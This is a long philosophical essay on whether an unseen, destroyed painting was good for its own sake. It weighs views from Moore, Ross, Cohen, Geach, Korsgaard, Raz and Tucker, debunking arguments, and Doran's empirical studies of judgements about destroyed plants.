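In his *Ethics* of 1912, Moore seems to have given up even the 1. He says tentatively that nothing seems to be intrinsically good unless it contains some feeling and also some other form of consciousness, and a world of unseen mountains contains neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as implicitly denying that beauty has value by itself. Moore doesn't discuss the two worlds there or explain what was wrong with his earlier judgement. So the later book gives us little reason to reject that judgement, beyond the fact that Moore apparently stopped believing it.

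Moore still rejected hedonism after this retreat. Sidgwick had argued that a world without consciousness, and in particular without pleasure, would have no value, so pleasure must be the only ultimate good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Moore's answer that this doesn't follow. Even if no life is good without some pleasure, and love without pleasure is worth nothing, a life with pleasure and love may be better than one with the same pleasure and no love.

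W. D. Ross agreed with Moore that goodness is a real and indefinable property, but he sided with Sidgwick about unseen beauty. In *The Nature of Goodness*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) divides most theories of value into those that treat goodness as a quality of a thing and those that treat it as a relation between the thing and something else. He says that anyone who holds a theory of the second kind is denying that anything is intrinsically good.

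Ross treats goodness as a quality but explains beauty by a relation, since he takes a thing's beauty to be its power to produce a certain kind of enjoyment in minds. This helps explain why beauty is missing from his list of basic goods. In a thought experiment similar to Moore's, he asks readers to imagine a universe without minds and expects them to find nothing there that is good in itself. Ross can agree that the canvas was beautiful, because it had the power to give enjoyment, but for him, as for Beardsley, that doesn't make it good for its own sake.

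### Worth caring about

Susan Wolf thinks that some things are worth caring about without being good *for* anyone, and that great works of art are among them. She rejects Sidgwick's assumption that beauty is worth seeking only if it benefits people. Reading good novels does make people's lives better, but on her view this is partly because good novels deserve the attention.

Suppose one man spends his retirement studying Bach, while another spends the same hours recording the number plates of passing cars, and they are equally content. If we think the first man has used his time better, the obvious explanation is that Bach's music is worth studying and the number plates are not. Someone who thinks only benefits to people matter may reply that studying Bach exercises more of the man's mind. But a complicated enough puzzle about number plates would exercise it just as much, and we would probably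 still think Bach was the better choice.

The burned canvas was good for nobody, except perhaps the painter. If Wolf is right, it may still have been good, and it would have deserved the care of anyone who cared about it. But her argument is most persuasive about works that people spend time on, because it starts from the difference good works make to their lives. Somebody could accept everything she says about Bach and still doubt that his music would matter in a universe where nobody could hear it.

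Among aesthetic primitivists, Shelley thinks that beauty needs no more explaining than pleasure does. Keren Gorodeisky and Eric Marcus say more about aesthetic value, without trying to reduce it to anything else. They think a thing has aesthetic value when it merits being experienced as meriting that very experience.

For example, a woman looking at a great painting is delighted by it, and part of her delight is that the painting seems to deserve it. By contrast, she may greatly enjoy a hot bath without feeling that it deserves her enjoyment, and if her sister prefers showers, her sister isn't failing to appreciate anything. The definition is circular in one way, since it describes an experience that refers to itself. That would be a serious fault in an attempt to explain aesthetic value by something simpler, but primitivists don't think such an explanation is possible.

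The definition applies even if nobody has the experience. A soldier can merit a medal she never receives because the only witness to her courage died in the same battle. Similarly, the canvas merited delight during the few hours it existed, although nobody came to see it. Leonardo's lethal painting merited delight too, whatever happened to people who looked. Even the canvas painted in the dark may have merited an experience that its pigment made impossible, but it is harder to say what that experience would have been of, since the colours would have turned black before anyone saw them.

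Primitivists can also explain more easily than hedonists why the lethal painting merits delight, because they can just point to the drawing and the colour. They still have to address creatures who love gravel and find mountains tedious. If mountains merit delight, these creatures are apparently missing something, however content they are. Some people will find this easy to accept about a painting but strange about mountains, which nobody made for anyone to enjoy.

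Even if primitivism is true, it doesn't follow that the canvas was good for its own sake. If a man thinks of a superb joke and dies before telling it, the joke was still funny, in that it merited laughter, but we might well doubt that it made the world any better. Primitivists can explain why the canvas was beautiful without viewers. To show that its existence was good, they need to explain why beauty makes the world better when funniness doesn't, or else accept that an untold joke makes the world slightly better.

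### The print and the film

Stang's argument in *Artworks are Not Valuable for Their Own Sake* mostly concerns what follows from a work's value as art. Many experientialists have wanted to hold both that this value comes from the experiences a work offers and that it therefore makes good works valuable for their own sake. They reason that seeing a painting is good for its own sake and nobody can see it unless it exists, so the painting must be good for its own sake too.

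Stang answers with the example of a dramatic rest in a Beethoven piano sonata. The sonata would not be the same piece without that silence, and we can suppose that the sonata is good for its own sake. But nobody thinks the silence is, since it matters only for what it contributes to the piece. If paintings contribute to experiences in the same way, they aren't good for their own sake either. Stang notes that this doesn't make paintings mere tools for producing experiences, because the rest isn't a tool for producing the sonata.

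Stang thinks experientialists should keep their view and give up the claim that artworks are valuable for their own sake as art. He gives little weight to the feeling that this claim must be true. Most people have never distinguished being good for its own sake from being good unconditionally, or from being good because of a thing's own nature, so they may not know which of these their feeling supports.

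Stang also argues that the claim has absurd consequences. He imagines a group of film-lovers, the Cinemaniacs, who insist on watching the original print that the editor physically put together. They admit a good copy looks exactly the same, but regard the original as far better art and pity anyone who has seen only a copy. Stang thinks they are making a fetish of the print, and that people who believe an original painting has an artistic value no perfect copy could have are doing the same.

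The best answer is that the Cinemaniacs are wrong about which thing is the work of art. A film can play in a thousand cinemas at once, and everybody who watches a faithful copy has seen the film. The Cinemaniacs' devotion to one strip of celluloid is therefore silly whether films are good for their own sake or only for the experiences they offer, so its silliness is not evidence for either view.

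Paintings seem different, because we usually identify a painting with a particular canvas. Stang could ask why we should, if a perfect copy looks the same. One reason is that the painter worked out her picture on that canvas, whereas the copyist only had to follow her. Stang might say that this gives the canvas historical rather than artistic value. He allows that artworks may be valuable for their own sake for reasons other than their artistic value. But if achievement counts towards how good a picture is as art, it matters how someone made it.

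This answer resolves the problem of the Cinemaniacs, but it doesn't show that paintings are good for their own sake. To show that, we have to reverse the order of explanation, as Grant does when he says that appreciating a painting is good because the painting is already good. The comparison with Beethoven's rest then no longer applies, because the painting doesn't get its value from the experience.

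The burned canvas was new and unknown, and it had no famous owners. If it was good for its own sake, the most likely reason is that it was a very good painting, so Stang's concession that some artworks are finally valuable for other reasons does little to explain its value.

### The last woman in the museum

If artworks are good for their own sake, destroying them should be bad in some way even when nobody will miss them. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on earth, who destroys every living thing he can before he dies. No other human being is left for him to harm, but he still seems to do something wrong. Routley was arguing for an environmental ethic that counts more than human interests. We can adapt his case to art by imagining that the last man destroys the works in a museum instead.

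Suppose the last woman alive spends her final afternoon burning paintings for fun, knowing that nobody would ever have looked at them again. If this seems wrong, it may be because the paintings were worth preserving, or because we are judging her character as a vandal. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) mentions a reply similar to the second explanation on behalf of ideal utilitarians, consequentialists like Moore who think that other things besides pleasure are good in themselves. They can say that destroying a beautiful work is vicious and that vice makes the world worse.

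But burning a pile of blank canvases for fun isn't vicious, so we still have to explain why burning the paintings is. Perhaps the paintings deserved better, or perhaps burning them is disrespectful to the people who painted them, as smashing their gravestones would be.

The case is clearer if nobody sets the fire. Suppose a faulty heater will burn down the museum the day after the woman dies. She can prevent this by switching it off, but she would have to climb two flights of stairs on bad knees. If Ross is right that nothing is good in a universe without minds, the paintings give her no reason to climb, although she may find the errand comforting. In 1903, Moore would have said that they do give her a reason. But he thought the value of unseen beauty was negligible, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he also thought pain a very great evil, so he would probably have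 said that she need not climb.

This museum still differs from the burned canvas because millions of people have seen its pictures. We can suppose that an unopened crate in the basement holds a painting as good as anything upstairs, which only its long-dead painter ever saw. If the woman has a reason to save the pictures upstairs because they are great paintings, she has as much reason to save the one in the crate. If she would make the effort to save the Chardins but not the painting in the crate, she may care mainly about what the Chardins have meant to people.

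### Replacing a statue

Suppose a sculptor can make a statue worth 101 units of value only by breaking up an existing statue worth 100. A consequentialist who counts beauty as a final good will normally say that he should, since the world gains one unit of value.

G. A. Cohen thought we have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. In a passage that Nebel quotes, Cohen says that someone who happily exchanges an old statue for a somewhat better one treats the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". Valuing a statue means caring about the statue itself, not only about how much value the world contains.

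Nebel agrees that we should care about the things themselves, but he doubts that this gives us a reason to preserve all of them. Nobody has reason to keep a chalk drawing on a pavement for ever. A pleasant sensation is good for its own sake, but if we could exchange it for a slightly better one, we should. He also imagines that somebody discovers what seems to be the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, but it turns out to be a fake by the medieval philosopher Averroes. Nebel thinks we would have reason to destroy the fake if that would bring back the original, whereas Cohen's principle favours the book that exists. Nebel says that none of these examples is decisive, but they make it hard to believe that we have reason to preserve something just because it exists and is good for its own sake.

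Samuel Scheffler's version of conservatism avoids many of these problems. As Nebel explains it, we have reason to preserve valuable things that we ourselves value. Valuing something in this way involves being attached to it, and we can be attached only to things we are acquainted with. Scheffler can therefore explain why a family should keep its old piano even when a slightly better one is for sale. But after the painter died, nobody was acquainted with her canvas, so on his view nobody had this kind of reason to save it from the fire.

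Cohen's principle applies to the canvas if the canvas was good for its own sake. Nebel prefers a third view, which protects valuable things "for whom things can be good or bad" and bases our reasons on concern for their good. This view clearly protects people, but it protects the canvas only if a fire can be bad for the painting itself, and not just for people who would have liked to look at it.

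*Irreplaceable Value* (Bradford 2024) analyzes what is lost when a great work is destroyed. Bradford imagines that a demon reduces the Sistine Chapel to rubble, and that the best living architects and artists then build an even more impressive chapel. The world may now contain more value than before, but we still have reason to mourn the old chapel. Bradford explains this by a kind of property that no new thing can acquire, such as having been painted by Michelangelo.

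Unrepeatable properties are extremely common. No other penny has the exact history of the one in your pocket, but that doesn't make your penny precious. So Bradford adds that the unrepeatable property has to be the basis of something that makes the object good. The Sistine Chapel ceiling displays great talent partly because Michelangelo painted it, and displaying great talent is plausibly a good feature. Many objects can share that feature, so she doesn't need one basic good for Michelangelo's ceilings and another for Stradivari's violins.

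On this analysis, the burned canvas could have been irreplaceable even if no one had seen it. It displayed the talent of a particular woman, and after her death nothing new could display it. But the analysis doesn't establish whether the canvas was good for its own sake, because Bradford assumes that works of art are good in this way and asks what makes their value irreplaceable.

Her account also suggests that an irreplaceable loss isn't mainly a loss of beauty. She treats colours as ordinary properties that other things can have, so a perfect copy of the canvas would presumably have been just as beautiful. But nobody could replace the painter's part in the original, which Moore's isolation test leaves out.

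Sass points out in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* that consequentialists can answer Cohen fairly simply, by counting a thing's history as a source of final value. If the old statue has 100 units of value for its beauty and another 15 for its place in the life of the city, replacing it with a new statue worth 101 would be a loss. The consequentialist then agrees with Cohen about the statue without accepting his principle. She can also say that we should replace an old thing when the replacement is better overall, whereas Cohen admits that his principle has limits but needs some way of drawing them.

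Cohen's defenders can stipulate that the totals already include history. Sass considers an old building and a convenient new one that is better, all things considered, by a tenth or a hundredth of a unit of value. It may still seem that we should keep the old building. The consequentialist can answer that people who think so haven't accepted the stipulation and still imagine that the old building is worth more. It is hard to see how either side could prove its point, since nobody has practice in noticing differences in value that small. Sass favors the conservative side, and suggests that we may owe historically significant things a kind of respect that doesn't depend on how much value they add, or that it is virtuous to stay connected with our heritage.

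Neither the extra 15 units nor respect for heritage does much to protect the burned canvas, which had almost no history. Cohen's principle should still protect it, because he meant the principle to apply to whatever is valuable in itself. We can test this by varying Sass's example of an artist who destroys one painting while making a better one. Suppose the painter had finished her masterpiece in spring, scraped it off in summer and used the same canvas for a slightly better picture, and nobody else had seen either. It is hard to feel that she mistreated the first picture. But if a museum curator scraped off a Chardin so that a slightly better painter could use the canvas, people would be outraged.

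Much of the outrage would be about the Chardin's history and other people's attachment to it, so it isn't strong evidence that an unseen painting is good for its own sake. A defender of Cohen can answer that the painter was entitled to do what she liked with her own work but may still have had a reason to keep the spring picture. She might well regret losing it, even while thinking the summer picture was better.

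## Good of its kind, and good only when someone sees it

The painter who scraped off her spring picture might regret losing it simply because it was a good painting. She can give this reason without having any opinion about how much value the world contains. Some philosophers would likewise agree that the canvas that burned was good, in some sense, but deny that the world was any better for containing it. Some of them rely on an analysis of the word "good". Others argue that a painting is good for its own sake only if someone appreciates it.

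### Big fleas and good cars

In 1956 Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* that "good" behaves more like "big" than like "red". A red book is red and is a book, but we can't split up "big flea" in the same way. If a big flea were simply big and a flea, it would also be a big animal, since fleas are animals. Geach calls words like "red" predicative and words like "big" attributive.

Geach uses the example of a car to show that "good" is attributive. You may see that a distant object is red, while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car. Together you know that it is a red car. But you couldn't discover that something is a good car by one of you learning that it is good and the other that it is a car. Geach concludes that nothing is simply good or bad, only a good or bad so-and-so, even when the speaker leaves out the noun.

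Geach argues that "good" can have the same meaning with every noun, even if good knives and good stomachs have no feature in common that makes them good. What makes a knife good would be no use in a stomach. He compares "good" to "the square of". We get the square of 2 by multiplying it by 2, and the square of 3 by multiplying it by 3. No single multiplier works for every number, but the phrase isn't ambiguous.

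Judith Jarvis Thomson held more broadly that all goodness is goodness in some way, so nothing is simply good. These ways aren't limited to being good of a kind, since a pie can be good to eat and a woman can be good at crosswords. Someone who says that the canvas was good therefore has to be able to say in what way, for example that it was a good painting or good to look at.

Louise Hanson applies the idea of attributive goodness to art. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks artistic value is just how good or bad something is as art, and that it depends on the work's other values, such as aesthetic, moral and cognitive value. Looking for artistic value as a further item alongside these is like seeing a university's libraries and sports centre, meeting its staff and students, and then asking where the university is.

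The encyclopedia adds that Nabokov's *Lolita* might be good art without being good *simpliciter*, or outright. Geach would reject this way of putting it, because he thinks nothing is good outright. So one can accept Hanson's claim about art and still think, unlike Geach, that some things are good outright.

Hanson's claim also does not imply that good art is worthless. Harris (2025), in *Shades of value*, even argues that aesthetic value is not a *kind* of value in the way that red is a kind of colour, but still insists that things with aesthetic value are valuable.

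### Forged banknotes and efficient poisons

Suppose a forger makes banknotes that no bank can detect, and a chemist makes a poison that kills quickly and leaves no trace. The notes and the poison are excellent of their kind, but most people would be glad to hear that both had burned. If the canvas was good only in this sense, the first premise of the lost-artwork objection is true but doesn't support the objection. The canvas was a good painting, but it doesn't follow that its existence was a good thing.

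Even if the canvas's quality had nothing to do with its effects, it doesn't follow that the canvas had final value. Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, warns against defining final value as any value that isn't instrumental, partly because being a good painting, a good automobile or a good tennis player would then count as final value.

A consequentialist can use this distinction, as she could use Sepielli's, to say that nobody has shown that the canvas's existence is good. With either distinction, she has to grant that the quality of the canvas doesn't depend on its effects.

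The consequentialist also can't adopt Geach's whole view, because she judges everything by whether its outcome is better or worse, and he thinks it makes no sense to ask whether an event was good or bad. His example is the murder of Julius Caesar. It was bad for Caesar as a living creature, but a fine end for someone who wanted people to worship him as a god. We can also ask whether the murderers acted well or badly, but Geach thinks there is no further question about whether the murder was a good event. If he is right, her theory fails along with the objection to it.

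"World", like "event", seems too empty a word to set a standard of goodness. A follower of Geach would therefore also refuse to call Moore's beautiful world better than the heap of filth until somebody said in what way it was better.

Many people will find this too strict. Suppose a drought ruins 10,000 farmers and makes one grain dealer rich. Geach can say it was bad for the farmers and good for the dealer, but people also want to say it was bad on the whole. A government deciding whether to build reservoirs seems to need that judgement.

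Geach could answer that the government only needs to know whether building the reservoirs would be a good act. He thinks that human acts can be good or bad, and that this matters to everyone because nobody can avoid choosing how to act. But it is hard to see how a government could know that building the reservoirs would be a good act without first judging that droughts are worth preventing, which seems very close to judging that they are bad.

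### Why be sorry about the painting and not the poison?

People are sorry when a masterpiece burns but not when a superb forgery does. The two may be equally good of their kind, so attributive goodness alone can't explain the difference.

Geach connects goodness with what people want, because someone who wants a certain kind of thing will normally choose a good one. Geach imagines a commando leader who needs burglars and cut-throats for a special job and so looks for good ones. The leader would presumably be sorry if his best cut-throat died, and people who want paintings will be sorry about the destroyed masterpiece in the same way.

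But regret for a masterpiece doesn't seem to depend on what people happen to want. If a man doesn't mind the fire because he has no use for pictures, we may think he is missing something, though we wouldn't think this about a man who has no use for cut-throats.

In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), Christine Korsgaard distinguishes judging that something is good of its kind from judging that it is a good kind of thing, as people do when they say that friendship, books or health are good. Paintings are presumably a good kind of thing and poisons are not, which would explain why nobody regrets the loss of the poison.

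Saying that paintings are a good kind of thing doesn't yet explain why losing a masterpiece is worse than losing a dull picture, since both are paintings. We could add that when a kind of thing is good, better examples of it matter more. That is plausible for medicines, because better medicines cure more people. But if paintings are good because of what they do for people, a masterpiece that nobody sees is like the medicine lost in the shipwreck, and we still have no reason to regret its loss.

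Perhaps we are sorry for someone's sake. Korsgaard's manuscript *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025) distinguishes being "just-plain-good" from being good of its kind and being good for someone, and argues that being good for someone comes first. The fire may have been bad for the painter, if the destruction of her life's work can harm her after her death. It was also bad for people who would have enjoyed the picture. This explains our regret over most real losses of art, but not over the painting in the unopened crate, which nobody was ever going to enjoy and whose painter died long ago.

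A defender could say that regret doesn't require the world to have become worse by some amount. Scanlon (2023) explains that he meant his "buck-passing" account of value as an alternative to the idea that goodness comes in amounts and that we have reason to promote whatever has more of it. On his account, to call something valuable is to say that its other features give us reasons to respond to it in certain ways. The colour and composition of the canvas might give people reason to admire it and to be sorry it burned, without anyone having to work out how much goodness the world lost.

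This seems the best way to make sense of the regret. But it depends on treating the canvas differently from the forged banknotes, whose excellence gives us no reason to be sorry that they burned. So it goes beyond the claim that the canvas was good of its kind.

The same difficulty comes up when someone could save a painting. The last woman in the museum learns that the crate in the basement holds a very good painting, and that the faulty heater will destroy it after her death. If the painting is only good of its kind, that gives her no reason to climb the stairs and switch off the heater. Geach would ask whether doing so is a good human act, but he doesn't try in his article to explain what makes an act good. A follower of Thomson would ask in what way saving the painting would be good. It might be good for the woman, if it comforts her, or loyal to the painter.

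### Conditions and sources

Regret is easier to explain if a great painting, presumably unlike a forgery, can be good for its own sake, but only when somebody appreciates it. This view relies on two distinctions from Korsgaard's "Two Distinctions in Goodness", one between ends and means and the other between things that have value in themselves and things that get it from elsewhere. Philosophers have often treated these as a single distinction and assumed that anything good as an end must be good regardless of everything else.

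Kant's view of happiness shows how value can be both final and conditional. Langton (2007) explains in *Objective and Unconditioned Value* that Kant thought people want happiness for its own sake, but that it is good only when a good will accompanies it. A torturer who enjoys his work and sleeps well is happy, and we may think there is nothing good about his happiness.

Langton thinks Korsgaard's distinctions leave out some cases. For example, a man called Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, neither for its own sake nor as a means of bringing anything about. Langton also points out that a thing can have instrumental value even if nobody values it, as penicillin did before anyone discovered what it could do. But she defines instrumental value as the value a thing has from its effects, and undiscovered penicillin had cured no patients. If it was already valuable as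 a medicine, its value must have come from effects it *could* have.

Tucker credits Derek Parfit with the example of a beautiful painting whose value depends on someone seeing or appreciating it, and Korsgaard with the example of a mink coat that is good only if somebody wants it. These examples may not work in the same way, because a condition of value is different from its source. A dinner is good only if nobody has poisoned it, but the cooking is what makes it good. A viewer may likewise be a condition of the painting's value, while the colour and composition are its source. It is more tempting to say that the coat is good because people want it.

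Korsgaard reads Kant as saying something like this about happiness. Langton describes three ways the value of happiness could depend on a good will: happiness might help people do their duty, they might deserve it, or they might choose it. She thinks Kant's main reason concerns desert. On that reading, the good will is a condition of the value of happiness, much as the absence of poison is of the dinner's value. But on Korsgaard's reading, happiness is good because a person of good will confers value on it by choosing it as an end.

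If caring about a painting could confer value on it in this way, Balzac's deluded master would have made his ruined canvas valuable by loving it. Langton says that a child may value a tattered teddy bear for its own sake although it has no value. Korsgaard might reply that a choice must be reasonable to confer value, since in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* she calls her account "rationalist" and contrasts it with subjectivism. But we would then want to know why it is more reasonable to care about a masterpiece than about a blank canvas, and the obvious answer is that the masterpiece is better.

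Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) agree with Korsgaard that some things are good for their own sake even though their value doesn't depend on them alone. But they think her argument from the source of value is misdirected, partly because "source" can mean either whatever confers value on a thing or the features that make it worth valuing. Even if a painting has value only because people care about it, they may care about it purely for its colours. The paper's clearer example is a dress that is valuable because Princess Diana wore it.

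So anyone who thinks the value of an unseen painting is conditional on someone appreciating it should say that appreciation is only a condition, and that the source of the value is in the painting. She can then deny that loving a bad painting makes it good, because a viewer can't bring out value that has no source in the painting.

### What paintings are for

She still has to explain why appreciation should be a condition. Poison spoils a dinner because it kills the guests, and the torturer's happiness isn't good because he doesn't deserve it. But the colour and composition of the canvas were the same whether or not anyone saw it.

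Joseph Raz's explanation is that valuable things fulfil their point only when someone engages with them suitably, such as by reading the novel or dancing at the party. An unread novel is rather like a feast that the cooks prepare and throw away. On Raz's view, an unseen painting can still have value, even though nobody has yet realised that value.

This view explains regret well. It is a pity that nobody saw the canvas, just as it is a pity that nobody ate the feast, and the fire ensured that nobody ever would see it. But if the canvas was going to stay in a sealed crate for ever, the view implies that burning it made things no worse. Some people will accept that, while others will feel that the fire destroyed something besides the opportunity to see it.

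If a painting is good only when someone sees it, we also need to explain why we should want someone to see it. Aspirin is useful only if somebody has a headache, but that gives nobody a reason to get one. People do have reason to open the studio door and look at the canvas. The natural explanation is that looking at a great painting is worth doing in itself, while having a headache isn't. But then perhaps the looking is good for its own sake, and the painting matters only as part of it, as Stang thinks.

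### When does someone have to look?

If a painting is good for its own sake only while someone is looking at it, the paintings in a museum lose this value when the doors close in the evening and regain it in the morning, which is hard to believe. A guard has as much reason to protect the Chardins at night as during the day.

It seems more sensible to require only that someone appreciates the painting at some time. But suppose two equally great pictures lie in neighbouring crates, and a curator will open one in fifty years and never open the other. On this view, the first is already good for its own sake and the second isn't, although no present difference between them explains why. A defender can point out that other judgements depend on the future in the same way. For example, whether a conversation on a train began a friendship depends on what the two people did later.

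That comparison helps, but the requirement gives an unexpected answer about the burned canvas. The painter saw it and may have appreciated it well. If she counts as an audience, the canvas met the requirement before the fire and so had final value. The view would then deny final value only to works like the composer's unheard symphony. A defender could insist on an audience other than the maker, but it is unclear why a neighbour's glance should add more to a painting's value than the attention of the painter, who understood it best.

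She could also say that a painting only needs to be one that someone *could* appreciate. The night guard and the unopened crate would then pose no problem for her view. But the canvas on its easel would meet that condition too, and her view would be close to that of Beardsley, who also attributed value to it because of a capacity nobody exercised.

### The painting or the viewing?

Tucker thinks that philosophers who believe in conditional final value attribute the value to the wrong thing. Suppose the friendship of Linus and Sally is good for its own sake only if it makes them happy. We could say that the friendship is good on that condition, or that their happy friendship is good. Tucker says we shouldn't say both, because we would be counting one good thing twice. He prefers to say that the happy friendship is good, since it includes everything that explains the value. He thinks it would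 be very strange to call the friendship good on condition that it is happy and then deny that the happy friendship is good.

The same argument applies to paintings. Suppose a painting has 10 units of final value on condition that somebody appreciates it. When a visitor appreciates it, there is also a larger situation, somebody appreciating a great painting, which seems to be worth 10. Nobody thinks the total is 20. If Tucker is right that we should assign the 10 to the larger situation, the painting itself is never good for its own sake, even when people appreciate it.

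This seems the most serious objection to conditional value, but it has a decent reply. A ten-pound note and the fact that it is in a drawer don't add up to twenty pounds, but that doesn't make the note worthless. We could avoid counting twice by giving the value to the painting and saying that the larger situation is good because of it. Elizabeth Anderson, whom Tucker quotes, observes that we love people and admire paintings. A restorer who spends a year cleaning a Chardin seems to care about the Chardin, not about the fact that somebody is appreciating it.

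Tucker admits that his worry about double counting may not be decisive, and that objects might have a final value of their own, which calls for love and care rather than for producing as much of it as possible. But he thinks the value of situations is more important to value theory, which mainly studies lives, outcomes and worlds. It is certainly what matters when we ask whether the *world* was better for containing the canvas. If appreciation is a condition of value, a situation in which a great painting exists and nobody ever appreciates it has no final value on that account.

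So if the last woman is sure that nobody will ever open the crate, the quality of the painting inside gives her no reason to switch off the heater. She would have a good reason to open the crate herself and look, but saving it unopened is harder to justify. Raz thought that people should respect valuable things even if they don't engage with them, so someone who never reads Proust still shouldn't burn the last copy. If we respect such things mainly so that someone may still enjoy them, this reason fails once it is certain that nobody will. But a firefighter who finds a sealed crate in a burning museum can't be certain of that, so she should carry it out if she safely can.

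## How far the intuition about unseen works can be trusted

The lost-artwork objection stipulates that nobody will ever see the painting, though a firefighter who found it in its crate couldn't be certain of that. The objection needs readers to accept the stipulation and still judge that the painting was good. Its first premise has little support besides this judgement, so the objection is weaker if we can explain why people make the judgement without supposing that it is true. Philosophers call such explanations debunking arguments.

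### Imagination, habit and the chance of discovery

Nobody in the story sees the canvas, but a reader who pictures it is in a way looking at it, and she may only be reporting that she likes what she sees. Doran, in *Aesthetic Animism*, suspects that something like this happens with Moore's two unseen worlds. He thinks someone who imagines the first world as beautiful as she can is likely to be moved, and then fails to set aside the value of her own experience when she judges that world.

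This may explain why people so easily prefer sunsets to filth, but it explains less about the canvas, because the story doesn't describe what was on it. A reader who hears only that the painting was as good as anything in the museums has little to enjoy.

We also can't dismiss a judgement just because it involves imagination. To judge that a hermit's toothache was bad, we have to imagine it, but nobody concludes that our imagining it made it bad. A hedonist will answer that the hermit felt his toothache, whereas nobody saw the canvas. That is true, but it is an appeal to her theory of value, not to the role of imagination. Those who deny that anything is good in a universe without minds rely on imagination too. Ross expected his readers to find nothing good in such a universe, and someone who pictures it as dark and silent may only be reporting how bleak she would find it there.

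A second debunking argument attributes the intuition to habit. Nearly every painting that people praise has given somebody pleasure, so they may go on praising paintings even when the pleasure is missing. This would explain why the judgement comes so quickly and why people keep it after learning that the canvas did nothing for anyone. But the habit should also carry over to other things that usually help people. Good medicine usually relieves suffering, yet few of us would be sorry to hear that a crate of it had spoiled in a place where nobody was ever going to be ill. A defender of the argument could reply that people learn to revere art but not medicine. That is probably true, but art might deserve the reverence.

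Even if the habit began with pleasure, people may now care about beauty for its own sake. Dorsch (2011), in *The Aesthetic Relevance of Empirical Findings*, makes a similar point about the theory that art began as a way of attracting mates. People may start going to the opera to impress someone they love, and keep going after that motive has disappeared. The origin of an interest doesn't settle what people are interested in now, or whether the interest is sensible. Habit can also bias people towards hedonism, since they spend much of their lives asking what things are for. A practical person may dismiss the unseen painting as useless before thinking about it.

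The third argument is that readers are told nobody will ever see the canvas but, without noticing, go on imagining that someone, such as a neighbour, might find it. This would explain why the fire seems such a pity, since it ends any chance of discovery. Many readers plausibly do think this way, because in ordinary life nobody can be sure that a thing will stay hidden for ever.

Hedonists have the same trouble with their own examples. Suppose a castaway enjoys the sun on his face for a minute and then dies. A hedonist says the minute was good for its own sake. But pleasure usually has further benefits, such as resting people or making them kinder, and a reader who agrees with the hedonist may be assuming those benefits without noticing, even though the castaway's death rules them out.

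### A planet nobody can visit

Suppose a woman can decide, without sacrificing anything, whether a distant planet will be ornate and beautiful or dull and simple. There is no chance that anyone will ever see it, and it will make no difference to anybody's life. She may still prefer the beautiful planet, if only weakly. If the planet mattered to her only because someone might visit it, she should have no preference.

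A woman who prefers that an unseen masterpiece survive may really be imagining a very small chance that someone will visit it, because people are bad at imagining a chance of zero. We could check this by varying the chance. If only visits matter, a masterpiece on a planet with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a visit should matter a thousand times as much as one on a planet with a one-in-a-million chance. If her preference stays just as strong from one in a thousand down to zero, she doesn't seem to be responding to the chance. But she may have stopped paying attention to the numbers, as people often do with very small probabilities.

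Another difficulty is that she will know about the planet, and the knowledge may please her. To rule this out, we can suppose she forgets the choice as soon as she has made it. She may still choose the beautiful planet. But a preference that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of anything, since people also have favourite numbers. Her preference would be stronger evidence if she gave up an afternoon for the beautiful planet.

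Economists sometimes ask people what they would pay to preserve a monument they never expect to visit. We couldn't learn much about the canvas from a generous answer, because the respondent may be paying for other people's visits or for the satisfaction of knowing the monument is there. To come closer to our case, economists would have to ask about a monument that nobody will visit or think about again.

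### Dahlias, pitcher plants and the last man

No experiment seems to have presented ordinary people with either the lost-artwork case or Moore's two worlds. The closest are two studies by Doran, which are about plants.

In the first study, 302 people in the United States looked at pictures of either five beautiful plants, such as a dahlia and a crocus, or five ugly ones, such as pitcher plants. Each person picked the most beautiful or the ugliest, concentrated on its beauty or ugliness, and rated the experience on 21 scales. They then learned that locusts had eaten the plant soon after the photograph, and rated how far they believed it had felt pain. The more a beautiful plant had moved people, producing a state that Doran calls ecstasy, the more they believed it had felt pain. This effect came from feeling tender, inspired or at one with the plant, not from merely feeling pleased or relaxed.

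The second study, with 270 people, added a version of Routley's last man. Fred and the plant survive an explosion that destroys all other life in the universe. In despair he pulls up the plant and shreds it, knowing that he will soon die and that nothing will then be left to eat the plant, look at it or imagine it. Participants judged whether Fred had done something wrong. Doran made him desperate rather than malicious so that people wouldn't condemn him just for being a vandal.

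Beauty raised people's wrongness ratings by two routes. In the first, people who found the plant beautiful felt ecstasy and therefore thought it could feel pain, which raised ratings by an estimated 0.25 points. In the second, ecstasy raised ratings by an estimated 0.73 points without going through any reported belief about pain. Ugliness also raised ratings, by 0.26 points, because disgust led people to attribute pain to the ugly plants. These figures measure how strongly certain feelings and beliefs influenced the verdict, not whether people on the whole thought it worse to shred a dahlia than a pitcher plant.

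Doran concludes that we should distrust the judgement that unseen beauty matters, because it comes partly from a false belief that beautiful things can feel pain. That is a good reason to discount part of the judgement, but the belief accounts for only about a quarter of the effect mediated by ecstasy. Doran suggests that some people may have thought of the plants as sentient without being willing to say so, or that being moved made the plants seem pure or purposeful. He also finds it suspicious that people object to the destruction only when beauty moves them, not when they merely recognise it.

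This last point seems less damaging than he supposes. Primitivists like Gorodeisky and Marcus think that people appreciate beauty by delighting in it. If they are right, someone who notes that a dahlia is beautiful but feels nothing hasn't fully taken in what Fred destroyed, which would explain why she minds less.

The studies also differ from the lost-artwork case in two ways that matter. People may be less inclined to credit a canvas with feelings than a dahlia, which is alive. And everyone who judged Fred had just been looking at a picture of the plant, even though nobody in his universe would ever look at it again. If imagination does distort judgements about unseen things, showing people the picture would make the distortion worse.

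### Originals and perfect copies

People don't judge artworks by their looks alone. *Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments in which participants read about an original object and an exact duplicate. The experiments varied the kind of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and how its maker had come to produce it. According to the British Psychological Society, Newman and Bloom concluded that people value an original partly because it is the product of an original performance and partly because the artist touched it.

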